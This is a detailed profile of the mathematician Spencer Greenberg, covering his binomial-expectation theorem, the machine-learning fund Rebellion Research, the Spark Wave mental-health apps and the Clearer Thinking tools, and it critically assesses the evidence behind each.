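# Spencer Greenberg: mathematician, founder of Spark Wave and host of the Clearer Thinking podcast

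## Mathematical training and the investment firm Rebellion Research

Spencer Greenberg is an American applied mathematician and entrepreneur. In his early twenties he co-founded Rebellion Research, a New York investment firm that used machine learning to choose stocks, and he earned a doctorate in mathematics while the firm was running. He later turned to psychology and the study of reasoning. His ventures in these fields include Spark Wave, a startup foundry (it creates companies from its own ideas, using shared staff and tools), the website and podcast Clearer Thinking, and a project that repeats newly published psychology studies.

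Greenberg's mathematical work and his career in finance overlapped for about a decade. Rebellion existed by July 2006 and began managing clients' money in January 2007. He was its chief executive in 2010 and its chairman in November 2014. He and one of his doctoral advisers published his best-documented theorem in 2013, and he received his doctorate in 2016. By May of that year he was giving interviews about Clearer Thinking, which already offered more than 20 programs, according to *Spencer Greenberg / Rebellion Research*, a personal wiki page of notes on his talks and press coverage.

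The theorem and the firm both involve machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions instead of following rules written by hand. The Princeton computer scientist Ryan Adams introduces the field with Tom Mitchell's 1998 definition, "the study of computer programs that improve automatically with experience". In an example from a 2012 panel that included Greenberg, a program uses a list of the teas a person has tried, and which ones they liked, to guess whether they will like the next one.

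A hedge fund is a private investment pool for wealthy people and institutions. It faces far fewer legal limits than a mutual fund on what it can buy and how much risk it can take. In *Hedge Fund Failures*, a Congressional Research Service report, Jickling and Raab (2006) counted about 8,000 hedge funds with more than $1 trillion under management. Fees can reach 20% of profits, according to the newspaper article *Hedge-Fund Leaders Fire Back After Study Questions Returns*. A quantitative or "quant" fund uses a mathematical model to pick its investments.

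### Columbia and the Courant Institute

Greenberg graduated magna cum laude from Columbia University's engineering school with a Bachelor of Science in applied mathematics and a minor in computer science, according to *Spencer Greenberg*, an undated biography on the website of TIGER 21, a network of wealthy investors. Before Rebellion, he worked on mathematics projects with Columbia professors, programmed for the asset manager Neuberger Berman and wrote software for a counter-terrorism think tank.

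He then entered the doctoral programme at the Courant Institute, New York University's centre for mathematics. The institute's *Using machine learning to make investment decisions*, a short notice about a Wall Street Journal interview, describes him as a doctoral student and co-founder of Rebellion Research. The degree took a long time. In a profile for the expert-advice site Clarity, Greenberg described himself as "A.B.D.", meaning he had finished everything but the dissertation. Rebellion had by then managed investors' money for over seven years, which dates the remark to 2014 or later.

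The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Spencer Greenberg* lists Greenberg's thesis as "Machine Learning at Extremes" (2016), with Esteban Tabak and Mehryar Mohri as advisers. The entry files it under computer science and has no abstract, so his papers are a better guide to his mathematical interests. They concern generalization, or how well a rule learned from a sample will work on new cases. After his doctorate, he co-wrote a 2019 paper on the subject with Mohri and four others, which ML Anthology's *Greenberg, Spencer* lists at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

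### The theorem with Mohri

Flip a biased coin m times, with probability p of heads on each flip. The number of heads, X, follows what mathematicians call a binomial distribution, and its expected value is mp. How likely is X to reach at least that value? One might guess about half the time, and for many flips of a fairly balanced coin the guess is good. It can fail badly when the flips are few or the coin is lopsided. Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Tight Lower Bound on the Probability of a Binomial Exceeding its Expectation*, proved a floor:

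If p > 1/m, then P(X ≥ mp) > 1/4.

The condition p > 1/m means that the expected number of heads is more than one. Some condition like this is necessary. With ten flips and p = 0.01, the expected number is 0.1, so a single head is enough to reach it, but the chance of getting at least one head is below 10%.

Learning theorists needed the inequality to prove certain bounds on how far a learned rule's error rate on the examples it has seen can stray from its true error rate. Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of the field, gave "relative deviation" bounds, which divide the gap by the square root of the true error rate and so are tighter for rules that rarely err. The standard proof uses a hypothetical second sample of the same size, on which the rule's errors must reach their expected number reasonably often. The number of errors in m independent cases is a binomial variable, so this requirement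 is the inequality above.

Vapnik had stated the result without proof, and later authors repeated it without proof or reference. Greenberg and Mohri searched the machine-learning and statistics literatures and found one attempted proof, which worked only when the number of trials was large enough. After they posted their preprint, researchers who had proved a similar theorem wrote to them, but that theorem covered only p < 1/2, which was too narrow for Vapnik's use.

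The proof starts from a saw-tooth pattern. Take ten flips. At p = 0.3 the mean is 3, and the chance of at least three heads is about 62%. Push p a hair above 0.3 and the mean passes 3, so now only four heads will do, and the chance drops to about 35%. It then climbs again until p reaches 0.4. In general, while p moves from just above k/m up to (k+1)/m, for a whole number k, reaching the mean always requires k + 1 heads, and a larger p only makes that easier. The probability is therefore lowest just to the right of k/m, where it approaches the chance of k + 1 or more heads from a coin with p exactly k/m. A continuous range of biases has become m − 1 separate cases, and the theorem follows if in each of them

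P(X ≤ k when p = k/m) ≤ 3/4.

For k = 1, the left-hand side is (1 − 1/m)^m + (1 − 1/m)^(m−1). This equals 3/4 at m = 2, and Greenberg and Mohri used its derivative to show that it never increases as m grows. For k of 2 or more, they used the Camp–Paulson approximation, which refines the usual bell-curve approximation to allow for lopsided distributions and has a known limit on its error. The approximation stays below 0.7053 and the error adds at most 0.0099, so the left-hand side is below 0.7152. It is therefore at most 3/4 in every case. Since p is strictly greater than k/m, the original probability is strictly greater than 1/4.

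The case m = 2 also shows why no constant larger than 1/4 works. With two flips and p just above 1/2, the expected number of heads is just above 1, so X reaches it only if both flips come up heads, which has probability p². This is 0.2601 at p = 0.51 and about 0.2510 at p = 0.501. As p approaches 1/2, the probability gets arbitrarily close to 1/4 but always stays above it.

Other mathematicians soon approached the problem differently. Pelekis and Ramon (2016), in *A lower bound on the probability that a binomial random variable is...*, gave a bound that depends on the variance mp(1 − p) and improves on 1/4 once the variance exceeds 8. Doerr (2018), in *An Elementary Analysis of the Probability That a Binomial Random Variable Exceeds Its Expectation*, gave an easier proof of the Greenberg–Mohri result, remarking that the original proof is not simple even though the result is very simple.

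Doerr replaced the calculus in the opening step with an argument about random numbers. If m numbers are drawn at random between 0 and 1, raising p can never lower the count of those below p. When a coin with p = k/m is tossed m times, the number of heads has mean and median k, so at least k heads turn up at least half the time. Doerr then subtracted the chance of exactly k heads, which is below √(m/(2πk(m−k))) by a standard estimate of factorials. The difference is above 1/4 whenever m is at least 20 and k is between 3 and m − 3, and Doerr worked through the remaining small cases by hand. The result is also slightly stronger, since the number of heads *strictly* exceeds its mean with probability at least 1/4 for p as low as about 0.29/m.

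Wiklund (2023) gave the last and shortest proof in *Another look at binomial and related distributions exceeding values close to their centre*, showing that, for whole numbers l, X exceeds its mean by at least l with probability at least 1/(2+l)^(2+l), provided the mean lies between 1 and m − l. Setting l = 0 gives 1/4 again, and l = 1 gives 1/27. The proof uses an old inequality of Wassily Hoeffding's, which compares m equally biased coins with m unequally biased ones that have the same total mean. Fixing one coin to always land heads or always land tails reduces a problem with m flips to one with m − 1, and repeating this leads to the smallest case.

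Wiklund called these proofs almost trivial once one sees that Hoeffding's result applies. Statisticians had used that result on binomial questions in the 1960s, so the theorem seems to have been provable earlier. Greenberg and Mohri noticed that a much-used statement had no general proof and provided one. Doerr lists uses of the theorem in machine learning and the analysis of randomized algorithms. Outsiders have examined it more thoroughly than anything else from Greenberg's early career.

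### How Rebellion Research worked

Alexander Fleiss, Jeremy Newton, Jonathan Sturges and Greenberg founded Rebellion. They appear together in the photograph accompanying *Rebellion's Artificial Intelligence Investing Pays Off* (Akasie, 2011). Greenberg's three co-founders had met in a mathematics class at Amherst College, and he joined them from Columbia.

Sources give different founding dates for Rebellion Research. *AI in Asset Management and Rebellion Research* (2022), a case study that Shen, Mo and colleagues wrote for a course at New York University's business school, gives 2003. They thank Fleiss for information. *Rebellion Research*, a copy of the firm's Wikipedia entry, also gives 2003. TIGER 21's biography of Greenberg gives 2005, when he was 22. Shen and colleagues date the first AI-based fund, with $2 million, to 2006.

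The earliest contemporary report is "Hedge Fund Toddlers", a BusinessWeek article from July 2006. According to the wiki page's extract, Fleiss wrote a trading program at 19 that flagged the shares of a bankrupt leasing company. He bought heavily at 37 cents, the shares rose to $3.70, and he put the winnings into Rebellion. The firm therefore existed by mid-2006. Fleiss later said in *Machines Seek Alpha* (Flanagan, 2013) that the initial technology took two years to develop. Counting back from the first client money in January 2007 puts the start of Greenberg's work at around 2005. The 2003 date may refer to an earlier partnership among the Amherst friends, but this is a guess.

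The founders agree that Greenberg built the system. Greenberg's Clarity profile credits him with designing the investment strategy, and Fleiss told Flanagan that he had funded the work while Greenberg did all the research on machine learning. Both men had an interest in the firm, but Fleiss had no obvious reason to give Greenberg undue credit.

The method was Bayesian. It started with probabilities drawn from past markets and revised them as new data arrived. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all shares beat the market in a given period, and that 60% of past winners and 40% of past losers had a low price relative to earnings. A share with a low price relative to earnings then has a 60% chance of beating the market. Each further factor changes that probability, and new data change the 60% and 40% figures.

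Greenberg gave the most concrete description of the program in November 2014, in insideAI News' *Spencer Greenberg, Chairman, Rebellion Research*. The program used many more than 30 factors, but about 30 were typically available for a given stock at a given moment. They covered value (whether the share was cheap), growth, momentum (whether its price had been rising) and the wider economy. The team considered Ruby and Java but wrote the software in Python, with the numerical library numpy, because they could implement new ideas quickly in it. Markets Media's *Machines and Algorithms Create Opportunities and Risk* (2013) quotes Fleiss as saying that machine learning added the ability to weigh many factors and change the weights.

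Rebellion looked for shares that would do well over two or three years and avoided high-frequency trading, where computers exploit price gaps that may last a fraction of a second. In 2013 its main strategy held about 120 stocks, and its data covered 44 countries, up from 15 at the start. A second strategy aimed for steady returns whether the stock market rose or fell.

People were still involved in trading, though accounts of their role are not quite consistent. Fleiss told Flanagan that there was "no human intervention" in deciding what to trade, but said in the same interview that a broker executed every trade and that a chief investment officer's most important duty was to check the AI's logic for a given investment. According to the copied Wikipedia entry, the algorithm, nicknamed "Star", gave a human trader a list of recommendations each morning. If Fleiss could veto a trade, the firm's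 returns depended on both Fleiss and the program, and nobody outside the firm could separate their effects.

### Size and performance

Rebellion stayed small. The blog post *Rebellion Research Hedge Fund* (2010) put the fund at $7 million and reported that Greenberg hoped to have a billion-dollar fund one day. It predicted that investors would regard the fund as unproven until it attracted larger clients. By November 2014 the firm had $20 million from 70 clients, an average of less than $300,000 each. Shen and colleagues give $21 million for 2021, when the quant firms D. E. Shaw and Two Sigma each managed more than $60 billion.

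Rebellion's assets barely grew in the seven years after 2014, while American share prices more than doubled. A fund that matched the market and kept its clients would have doubled too. If the two asset figures cover the same accounts, either clients withdrew about as much as the fund gained or its returns fell well short of the index.

Rebellion's boldest claim is that it beat the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, by "almost 40-50% in cumulative returns" after fees in the nine years following its 2007 launch. The figure comes from *The Promise and Peril of Big Data and Machine Learning on Wall Street*, a late 2016 paper by Zach Grena that draws on the firm's pitch book and that the firm republished on its blog.

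The phrase can be read two ways. If Rebellion's investors ended with 1.4 to 1.5 times what the index would have given them, Rebellion beat the index by 3.8% to 4.6% a year. But Grena's paper also reports total gains of almost 125% for Rebellion and about 75% for the index. The difference of 50 percentage points suggests that Grena was subtracting one gain from the other. In that case, an investor with $100 would have ended with $225 instead of $175, or 1.29 times as much, and Rebellion's advantage was about 2.8% a year.

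The benchmark figure is accurate, since the S&P 500 gained close to 75% with dividends included from the start of 2007 to the end of 2015. But the paper is careless elsewhere. It says Rebellion had "almost 20 billion" in assets, presumably a slip for million, and dates the 125% from 2005, two years before the firm started taking clients' money.

No comparable check supports Rebellion's own figure. Shen and colleagues also describe the global strategy as far ahead of the index, but their evidence is a chart from the company's website. They open with the strategy's return of 6.8% before fees for the first three quarters of 2021, and quote Fleiss presenting this as part of a history of outperformance. The S&P 500 returned about 16%, including dividends, in those nine months.

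An audited record would have to cover every client account from January 2007 onward, including closed accounts and abandoned strategies, with monthly returns after fees. It would also have to show the fund's risk, since a riskier portfolio can beat an index in good years without any skill in choosing shares. Returns should be compared with a world index as well as the S&P 500, because Rebellion bought shares in dozens of countries.

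Even then, nine years is short enough that the claimed record could reflect either a good algorithm or ordinary luck. If the fund's annual return typically differed from the index by 8 percentage points in either direction, which is plausible for a portfolio of this kind, chance alone would move the nine-year average by about 2.7 points a year (8 divided by the square root of 9), almost all of the 2.8% edge.

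The firm's famous forecasts are even weaker evidence. Fleiss told Flanagan that the system turned negative on American real estate in April 2007 and made an early call on Greece in September 2009, a month before the major agencies downgraded its debt. Even if this is accurate, a program that rates shares, bonds and currencies across dozens of countries every day will make some good calls by chance, and without the full list of its ratings it is impossible to tell how often it was wrong.

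Greenberg was chairman of Rebellion in November 2014, the latest date for which his position there is documented. A Rebellion Research press release (2016) names Fleiss as chief executive that August. Public sources do not include the date or terms of Greenberg's departure, so it is unclear how much of the firm's later record he was responsible for.

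## Spark Wave and its tools for psychology research and mental health

Greenberg founded Spark Wave in 2016, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. He wanted the companies it created to tackle social problems such as depression. The most detailed account of its early years is Robert Wiblin's interview *Spencer Greenberg on speeding up social science 10-fold*, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published in October 2017.

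### How the foundry worked

Spark Wave started with product ideas and then found people to run them, whereas venture capitalists usually choose among founders who already have an idea. Small teams built early versions of about 11 products at the same time, and when one looked promising, Greenberg recruited a chief executive to develop it into a separate company. He had recruited three by the time of the interview. Suitable candidates wanted to run a startup but had not settled on an idea, so they told Greenberg what they valued and he looked for a product that matched. They did not need to be programmers, because Spark Wave handled the technology.

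Greenberg thinks résumés and interviews predict ability poorly, so he had applicants do samples of the work. He especially wanted persistence in a chief executive. He told the podcaster Miles Lasater in *Spencer Greenberg, Founder of Smart Wave* (the title misnames the company) that entrepreneurship is "the world punching you in the face between 10 and 100 times".

Greenberg gave Wiblin several reasons for his choice of products, though he did not describe a formal selection method. He thought he had an advantage in building technology, and software can reach many more people at little extra cost. He considered mental health a neglected source of enormous suffering. His teams could use the research tools to test their other products before releasing them. His larger ambition was a "company creating machine" that could move from one industry to another.

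Spark Wave's description of itself has since partly changed. Hachette Book Group's *Spencer Greenberg, PhD*, an author biography online in January 2026, calls it a "psychology research organization" that also builds products, while Clearer Thinking's *Meet the Team* still used "startup foundry" in May 2026. The newer phrase fits what remains of Spark Wave, since the two mental health apps became separate companies and the projects that Clearer Thinking names as part of Spark Wave are itself, GuidedTrack and Positly.

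### GuidedTrack and Positly

GuidedTrack is a simple programming language for people who are not programmers. Greenberg's example is a sleep expert who wants to build an app for insomnia. The expert could hire a programmer and spend months explaining the subject, or learn GuidedTrack and write the app directly. Programs can branch, so a user's answer determines what appears next. They can also randomly assign people to different versions for an experiment. If a technique works in a study, the same code can become an app. In 2017 GuidedTrack was not yet open to the public, but 80,000 Hours and the writer of Clearer Thinking's interactive tools already used it.

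Positly, which Greenberg also called Task Recruiter in the interview, recruits study participants. It is built on top of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. Researchers can limit a study to men, for example, or to a certain age group, and can invite people back for a second study or exclude them from it. Greenberg estimated that recruiting for a laboratory study could take 10 or 20 times more money and time than recruiting online.

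Mechanical Turk workers are younger and more comfortable with technology than Americans in general. Greenberg replied that they should be compared with the people a study is about, and that his apps' likely users were also young and technically minded. This argument is reasonable for testing an app, but it does not help a psychologist studying people in general.

By 2023 Positly also had seven checks against bots and careless respondents, including attention tests, blocks on repeated use of the same internet address, and a review of each worker's record on earlier tasks (Sandkühler, Kahl and colleagues, 2025, *The Immediate Impact of App-Based Psychotherapeutic Exercises on Anxiety*). For the trial in that paper, the researchers planned to recruit 5,550 anxious participants online, but recruitment was much slower and more expensive than expected, and they finished with 1,108.

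### UpLift

UpLift is an app for depression that uses methods from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to notice and change thoughts and habits that keep them depressed. In the version Greenberg described in 2017, users did one or two 30- to 40-minute sessions a week, with homework in between. Users who skipped the homework worked through the reasons and made a plan for next time.

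UpLift became a separate for-profit company under Eddie Liu, who had already built a free mental health app with over a million downloads. Liu left medical school in 2017 to create a CBT program and then met Greenberg, who was working on the same idea. According to Hypepotamus' *UpLift, A Science-Backed App for Depression Sufferers, Raises $1M Seed*, UpLift came out in 2018 and had 20,000 downloads and 1,000 paying users by mid-2019, when the nonprofit Laidir Foundation invested $1 million.

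Greenberg told Wiblin that the first 80 people to complete the program had depression scores 50% lower after about a month, and that nearly all the improvement remained six months later. Wiblin called the effect "almost suspiciously large". Greenberg agreed and said it was stronger than he had expected.

Brietbart and Krzeminska (2021), in *Announcing: Mind Ease acquires UpLift*, report that the average PHQ-9 score among 81 completers fell 52%, from 9.45 to 4.51. The PHQ-9 is a standard depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The usual threshold for moderate depression is 10, so the average completer started just below it.

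A figure for completers leaves out everyone who quit. HIT Consultant (2019) gives 120 participants for the pilot, which suggests that about a third did not finish. People who feel no better have more reason to stop, and leaving them out makes the average improvement look larger. Greenberg explained to Wiblin that the usual remedy is an "intention-to-treat" analysis, which counts everyone who enrolled and in one version assumes that dropouts gained nothing. If all 120 people started at the same average score and the 39 who left did not improve, the average score would have fallen by about 35% instead of 52%. Greenberg said that his team had also done this kind of analysis, but the result he gave was for completers. Hypepotamus reported a 50% fall among the 120 participants without saying that the figure was for completers.

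Even 35% would not measure the app's effect, because people tend to look for help when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel better a month later anyway. Some may also have started medication or seen a therapist. The six-month results do not show that the app caused the improvement, because a natural recovery can also last six months. To measure the app's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign some applicants to wait, then subtract the waiting group's improvement from that of the app's users.

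The pilot had no such group. Brietbart and Krzeminska acknowledged this and hoped to run a randomised trial, but none seems to have followed. UpLift may well help people, since it uses methods with good evidence behind them, but how much it helps is unknown.

Mind Ease, Spark Wave's anxiety app, took over UpLift in October 2021, with a plan to merge the two products. UpLift was last updated on 12 October 2022, according to AppGoblin's *UpLift*, and apparently nobody is developing it now. The app was still in Apple's App Store in May 2026, where its listing still advertised the pilot result.

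### Mind Ease

A Mind Ease user who feels anxious opens the app, rates the feeling on three sliders, does an exercise lasting a few minutes and rates the feeling again. The exercises include breathing, muscle relaxation, mindfulness and challenging one's worried thoughts. Brietbart pointed out when launching a test version in 2018 that measuring every exercise the same way makes it possible to compare them.

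Peter Brietbart ran the project with Greenberg's support, and it became a British company, Mind Ease Labs, with £1 million in funding and 12 staff by 2021. Installs rose from 3,500 in 2019 to 60,000 in roughly the first ten months of 2021, but growth was still a problem. *Mind Ease: Pivoting to Help People with Panic Attacks* (Krzeminska, 2023) reported that an app for everyone with anxiety had proved too generic, and that the company would concentrate on panic attacks. By June 2024 the App Store listed the app as Mind Ease's *Panic Attack Help*. It is unclear whether the company is still operating in 2026.

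The evidence for Mind Ease is much better than that for UpLift. Sandkühler and colleagues, who included Greenberg and Brietbart, randomly assigned 1,092 anxious Americans to one of 12 exercises or one of two control groups. One control group read a text about anxiety, and the other carried on as usual for seven minutes. The researchers preregistered the trial, meaning they published their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data.

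Every exercise reduced anxiety more than either control did. The average advantage was 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call large, and ranged from 0.5 for working through a list of common thinking errors to 1.5 for mindful breathing. Participants started at about 61 on a standard anxiety scale from 20 to 80, and those who did an exercise improved by about 6 points more than those who carried on as usual.

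The trial measured how people felt minutes later, not whether they were less anxious the next day, and it did not select people who have panic attacks. Participants knew that the study was about reducing negative feelings, so those who got an exercise probably expected more improvement than the controls did. Some of the 0.8 may come from that expectation.

The researchers also changed the target sample size after looking at the first 582 results, a practice that can produce false positives. This probably matters little here because the differences were too large to be flukes. One group was supposed to get exercises chosen by the app's machine-learning algorithm, but a bug sent them the wrong recommendations and the researchers discarded the data, so the trial provides no evidence on whether the algorithm helps.

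Mind Ease paid for the study and helped to design it. The company had agreed in writing that the results would be published whatever they were, and Sandkühler and colleagues gave the final say to Jan Brauner of Oxford, who took no money from Mind Ease or related organisations. They also made the data public. These are good safeguards, but a trial by people with no stake in the app would still be useful.

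The evidence for lasting benefits is much weaker. Krzeminska cites an independent estimate that Mind Ease saves 0.25 disability-adjusted life years per user, equivalent to about three months of full health. That seems implausibly high without evidence that the relief lasts. Hauke concluded in *An evaluation of Mind Ease, an anti-anxiety app* that apps can reduce anxiety but are probably less effective than offline treatment.

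### Holding out data

Greenberg's main methodological proposal in the 2017 interview came from machine learning. He suggested that researchers put about 20% of a dataset, chosen at random, "in a vault". They could then explore the other 80% freely, even running 100 analyses, before choosing the few most important findings and checking them on the data in the vault.

If a psychologist runs 100 tests of effects that do not exist, about 5 will look real by chance at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. If the psychologist tests those 5 again on the held-out data, each has another 5% chance of passing, so the expected number that pass both tests is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, or an average of one false finding in every four such projects. Requiring the second result to point in the same direction as the first halves that number.

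Holding out a fifth of the data to confirm a result requires a larger sample. In an experiment with two equal groups and a real but modest effect of 0.3 standard deviations, about 350 people are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For the held-out fifth to have the same chance of confirming it, that fifth alone needs 350 people, so the whole study needs 1,750. With only 500 people in total, the effect would pass both tests about 27% of the time.

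A stricter threshold is sometimes the better choice. Testing all 500 people once at a threshold of 0.0025 would also let through 0.25 false findings out of 100 on average, and would detect the same real effect about 63% of the time. But this works only if the researcher knows how many tests they ran, and someone exploring a dataset by trying different subgroups, measures and exclusions soon loses count. The vault still works then, as long as nobody looks inside early and then revises the analysis.

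Greenberg prefers this to relying on a single preregistered study, because researchers often learn from their first study that they asked the wrong question. He said his team once ran about 14 studies on one question. However, holding out data protects only against chance findings. If unhappy users drop out of a depression study, they will be missing from both parts of the data, and the vault data will show the same inflated result.

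### The habit study

When Greenberg spoke to Wiblin, his team was testing 22 small techniques for forming a habit, such as telling a friend or putting up a written reminder. Lopez (2019) reported the results for Clearer Thinking in *Want to form some new daily habits?*. Participants picked a daily habit, such as exercising or reading, and described exactly what would count as doing it. Most of those who received techniques got five of the 22 at random. Other participants chose their own five, learned an established goal-setting method called WOOP, or got no technique.

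Researchers can test many techniques at once by giving people random combinations of them. Each technique appears with many different others, so a statistical model can estimate how much it adds on average when the others are held constant. The final analysis covered 477 people, who filled in 1,256 surveys over four weeks.

People who used any technique practised their habit on 0.28 more days a week than the controls. One technique, "Habit Reflection", stood out, adding 0.70 days a week. People using it recall a habit they formed, work out what helped, and plan to do the same again. Four others looked promising but uncertain, and Lopez found no detectable effect for the remaining 17. Email reminders made no clear difference, and people who chose their own techniques did no better than those who got random ones. WOOP looked helpful in the first week, but the benefit then disappeared.

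With 22 tests at the 0.05 level, there is roughly a two-in-three chance of at least one false positive if none of the techniques work. Lopez reports that Habit Reflection's result was strong enough to survive a correction for this. But the analysis treated up to three surveys from the same person as independent, which makes results look more certain than they are. Each technique was randomly assigned to only about 55 people, judging by the number of surveys. Of the 742 people who completed the screening, only 316 answered all three surveys.

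Lopez does not mention held-out data, although Greenberg was recommending the method while the study was under way. Clearer Thinking did better in one respect by running a new experiment. Sadurska (2022), in *Does a simple tool cause people to create habits more reliably?*, randomly assigned 404 people either to a program combining the five best techniques or to a similar-looking program without them. Over eight weeks the first group practised on 4.15 days a week and the second on 3.54.

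The gap was largest in the first week, at 1.35 days, then fell to between about 0.3 and 0.6 in weeks two to seven and 0.11 in the eighth. Sadurska repeated the analysis with unreported days counted as failures, and the gap seems to have shrunk to 0.28 days. (The published table's labels appear to be swapped, since replacing missing numbers with zeros can only lower an average.) The program as a whole probably helps people for a short time. Because everyone in the first group got all five techniques, the trial cannot confirm that Habit Reflection was the one that worked.

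### Companies that do harm

Greenberg also told Wiblin that companies often do harm, and that it is a mistake to assume a product must be good because people buy it. He described four ways this can happen. Customers may be unable to tell whether a product works, as with a supplement for heart health. A company may exploit irrational behaviour, for example by selling lottery tickets to people who overestimate their chances or by making an app that people use longer than they want to. A company may also help one group at another's expense, like a maker of software for sending spam, or hurt bystanders, like a factory that dumps waste in a river.

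Wiblin suggested a fifth: a mildly useful startup can still do harm by taking workers and investment away from something better. Greenberg agreed about the workers, whose time can't be recovered, but worried less about the money, because it goes to employees who can spend it on something else.

The argument is a convincing reply to the view that every sale makes the world better. It does not show how many startups do harm, which would require counting them and estimating their effects. Greenberg declined to name any harmful technology company.

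The first problem applies most to his own apps. A depressed person who feels better after a month of using UpLift cannot know whether the app was responsible. Its App Store page describes it as "tested, and shown to work", but a pilot without a control group cannot show that. Mind Ease has better evidence because it paid for a proper trial, though the trial supports a claim of quick relief from anxiety, not one about panic attacks in particular. Customers can judge GuidedTrack and Positly more easily because researchers can see whether a survey runs and whether participants turn up, though they can't always tell whether participants answered honestly.

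Subscriptions raise the second problem, because people forget to cancel them. One UpLift reviewer complained of being charged $70 at the end of a seven-day trial, after the app had recommended waiting several days between sessions. The company replied that a promised reminder had failed to arrive, and offered a refund. A week is a short trial for a program with weekly sessions, though one complaint is weak evidence and other reviewers praised the staff.

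Liu defended the for-profit model to Hypepotamus, saying that a profitable company can keep helping people without constantly asking for donations. Greenberg's view of companies suggests a risk in this. He described them to Wiblin as machines that roughly maximise profit for their owners, and do good or harm depending on which is more profitable. A foundry that hands its products to new chief executives and investors gives up some control over whether those products do good or harm.

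## The Clearer Thinking website, podcast and book

Greenberg created ClearerThinking.org, a website of free interactive programs for making decisions, spotting errors in reasoning and changing habits. According to *Tools for creating positive habits, making better decisions, and understanding your thoughts* (2020), You Are Not So Smart's notes to a podcast interview with him, he wanted the site to address why people so often regret their own decisions. The organisation behind the site also publishes a newsletter, hosts his podcast and runs replications of new psychology studies.

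Greenberg probably started the Clearer Thinking website between late 2011 and early 2016. A biography that Nikola Danaylov published with an interview in September 2011 mentions Greenberg's other websites but not this one, and by May 2016 the site had more than 20 programs. A site that size was probably older than Spark Wave, which was founded in 2016, although Clearer Thinking credits the company with the launch.

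Clearer Thinking had 40 tools by October 2020, according to *Level Up Your Decision-Making with Social Scientist Spencer Greenberg* (Sparks, 2020), and over 80 in 2026. The number of users is harder to track, because Wiblin put it at over 150,000 in 2017 and Greenberg's 2026 biography gives only "hundreds of thousands". The newsletter grew from over 250,000 subscribers to the over 400,000 reported in Clearer Thinking's *Our Mission*.

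Clearer Thinking describes itself as a "not-for-profit project" in *Get Professional Coaching and Research-Backed Assessments*. Its money comes from grants, Spark Wave and members, who pay for extras such as coaching and ad-free podcasts. It tells donors that gifts under $1,000 are not tax-deductible and asks anyone who wants a deduction to get in touch. Donors to a registered American charity can normally deduct gifts of any size, so the project is probably not itself a charity and may pass larger donations through one.

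### How the tools are made

Clearer Thinking defines its impact as the number of people it reaches multiplied by the average value each person gets. It keeps its tools free because it thinks charging would lose it many users without making the tools much more valuable. Subscriber counts give some indication of reach, but the value each user gets is much harder to measure.

Some tools train a single skill. Calibrate Your Judgment, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy suggested and Muir (2019) introduced on the site's blog, has thousands of questions. Users answer some of them and say how confident they are in each answer. The program then charts how well calibrated they are. A well-calibrated person is right about 90% of the time when 90% confident.

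The team usually starts work on a new tool by reading the academic literature. It then recruits about 40 Americans through Positly to try an early version, and invites about 15,000 volunteers on a mailing list to try the next one. These testers say what they disliked, whether they would recommend the tool, and whether they think it would help or harm people if millions used it.

The team also asks people in its studies to explain their answers, which once helped it avoid a serious mistake. It had designed a study to measure the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it. The explanations showed that the questions instead measured people's discomfort at leaving food unfinished when eating with someone else (Clearer Thinking, 2017).

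### The Decision Advisor

The Decision Advisor, which Clearer Thinking launched in 2017, is for big personal decisions. In the original version, the user first names the decision, such as whether to take a job in another city. Because people often consider only two or three options, the user then tries to think of more, such as doing the new job remotely for a year. Next the user considers who or what could provide useful information, and reads about cognitive biases (common errors of judgment) that could affect the choice.

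The last part is an expected value calculation. The user lists the good and bad consequences of each option and gives each consequence a probability and a value. The program multiplies each value by its probability and adds up the results.

In a made-up example, staying put scores zero. Moving has a 75% chance of bringing more interesting work, worth 8 points, and a 50% chance of weakening old friendships, worth −6, so its expected value is 6 − 3 = 3. Remote work has a 50% chance of the same benefit and a 10% chance of the same loss, so its expected value is 4 − 0.6 = 3.4. The user sees a bar chart with remote work slightly ahead. If remote work's chance of the benefit were 40% instead of 50%, its expected value would fall to 2.6 and moving would score higher, so a close result depends heavily on guesses.

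In the first study of the Decision Advisor, Iwama, Greenberg and colleagues (2019) had 99 people compare a decision they made using the tool with an earlier one they had made alone. The participants reported fewer biases and less regret for the assisted decision. However, the earlier decision had had more time to go wrong, and people may also be more generous about a decision they have just made with a tool that the researchers obviously hope will help.

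A grant later paid for a randomised trial, which *Decision Advisor* (Sadurska, Greenberg and Castle, 2024) describes. The researchers recruited people who had a decision to make and would know within six months how it had turned out. One group used the tool. The control group only stated the decision, the number of options and the option they thought best. When the outcome was due, both groups answered 13 questions about satisfaction and regret, and the researchers subtracted regret from satisfaction to get a score between −4 and 4.

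The tool's users scored 2.00 on average and the controls 2.38. Most of the statistical evidence for a difference came from regret, which was 1.04 among users and 0.84 among controls. The tool, one of the main ones on the site, therefore appeared to increase regret, which Greenberg had built the site to help people avoid. The difference in satisfaction could have been due to chance.

The evidence of harm is weak, though. The p-value was 0.045, just under the usual threshold, and the data are consistent with a true difference of anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.75 points. Only 194 of the 917 eligible people answered the final questions. Among those who had made a decision, 56% of the tool's users and 46% of the controls answered, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. The trial is better evidence that the tool had no large benefit, unless its happiest users were the ones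 who didn't answer.

Sadurska and colleagues looked for a cause in the answers to individual questions. The only significant difference was that the tool's users agreed more strongly that they had postponed the decision for too long. The tool may have encouraged people to delay, but with 13 questions, one significant difference is fairly likely to arise by chance. If the regret score is a simple average of its ten questions, this question accounts for only about a fifth of the difference in regret.

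More worryingly, users' average confidence in their choice rose from 70% to 77% while they used the tool, yet they later rated their decisions slightly lower than the controls rated theirs. Clearer Thinking's normal testing relies on people's opinions of a tool just after they use it, and the Decision Advisor had passed that testing in 2017.

Clearer Thinking took the tool down and later relaunched a shorter version. Travis M. and Greenberg explain in *A tool to help you with tough decisions* that they removed the parts on gathering information and on biases because they had too little data to show that these were harmless. They kept the search for new options and the expected value calculation. Three quarters of users had become more confident during the calculation, and those who changed their minds during it were no less happy with their decisions later.

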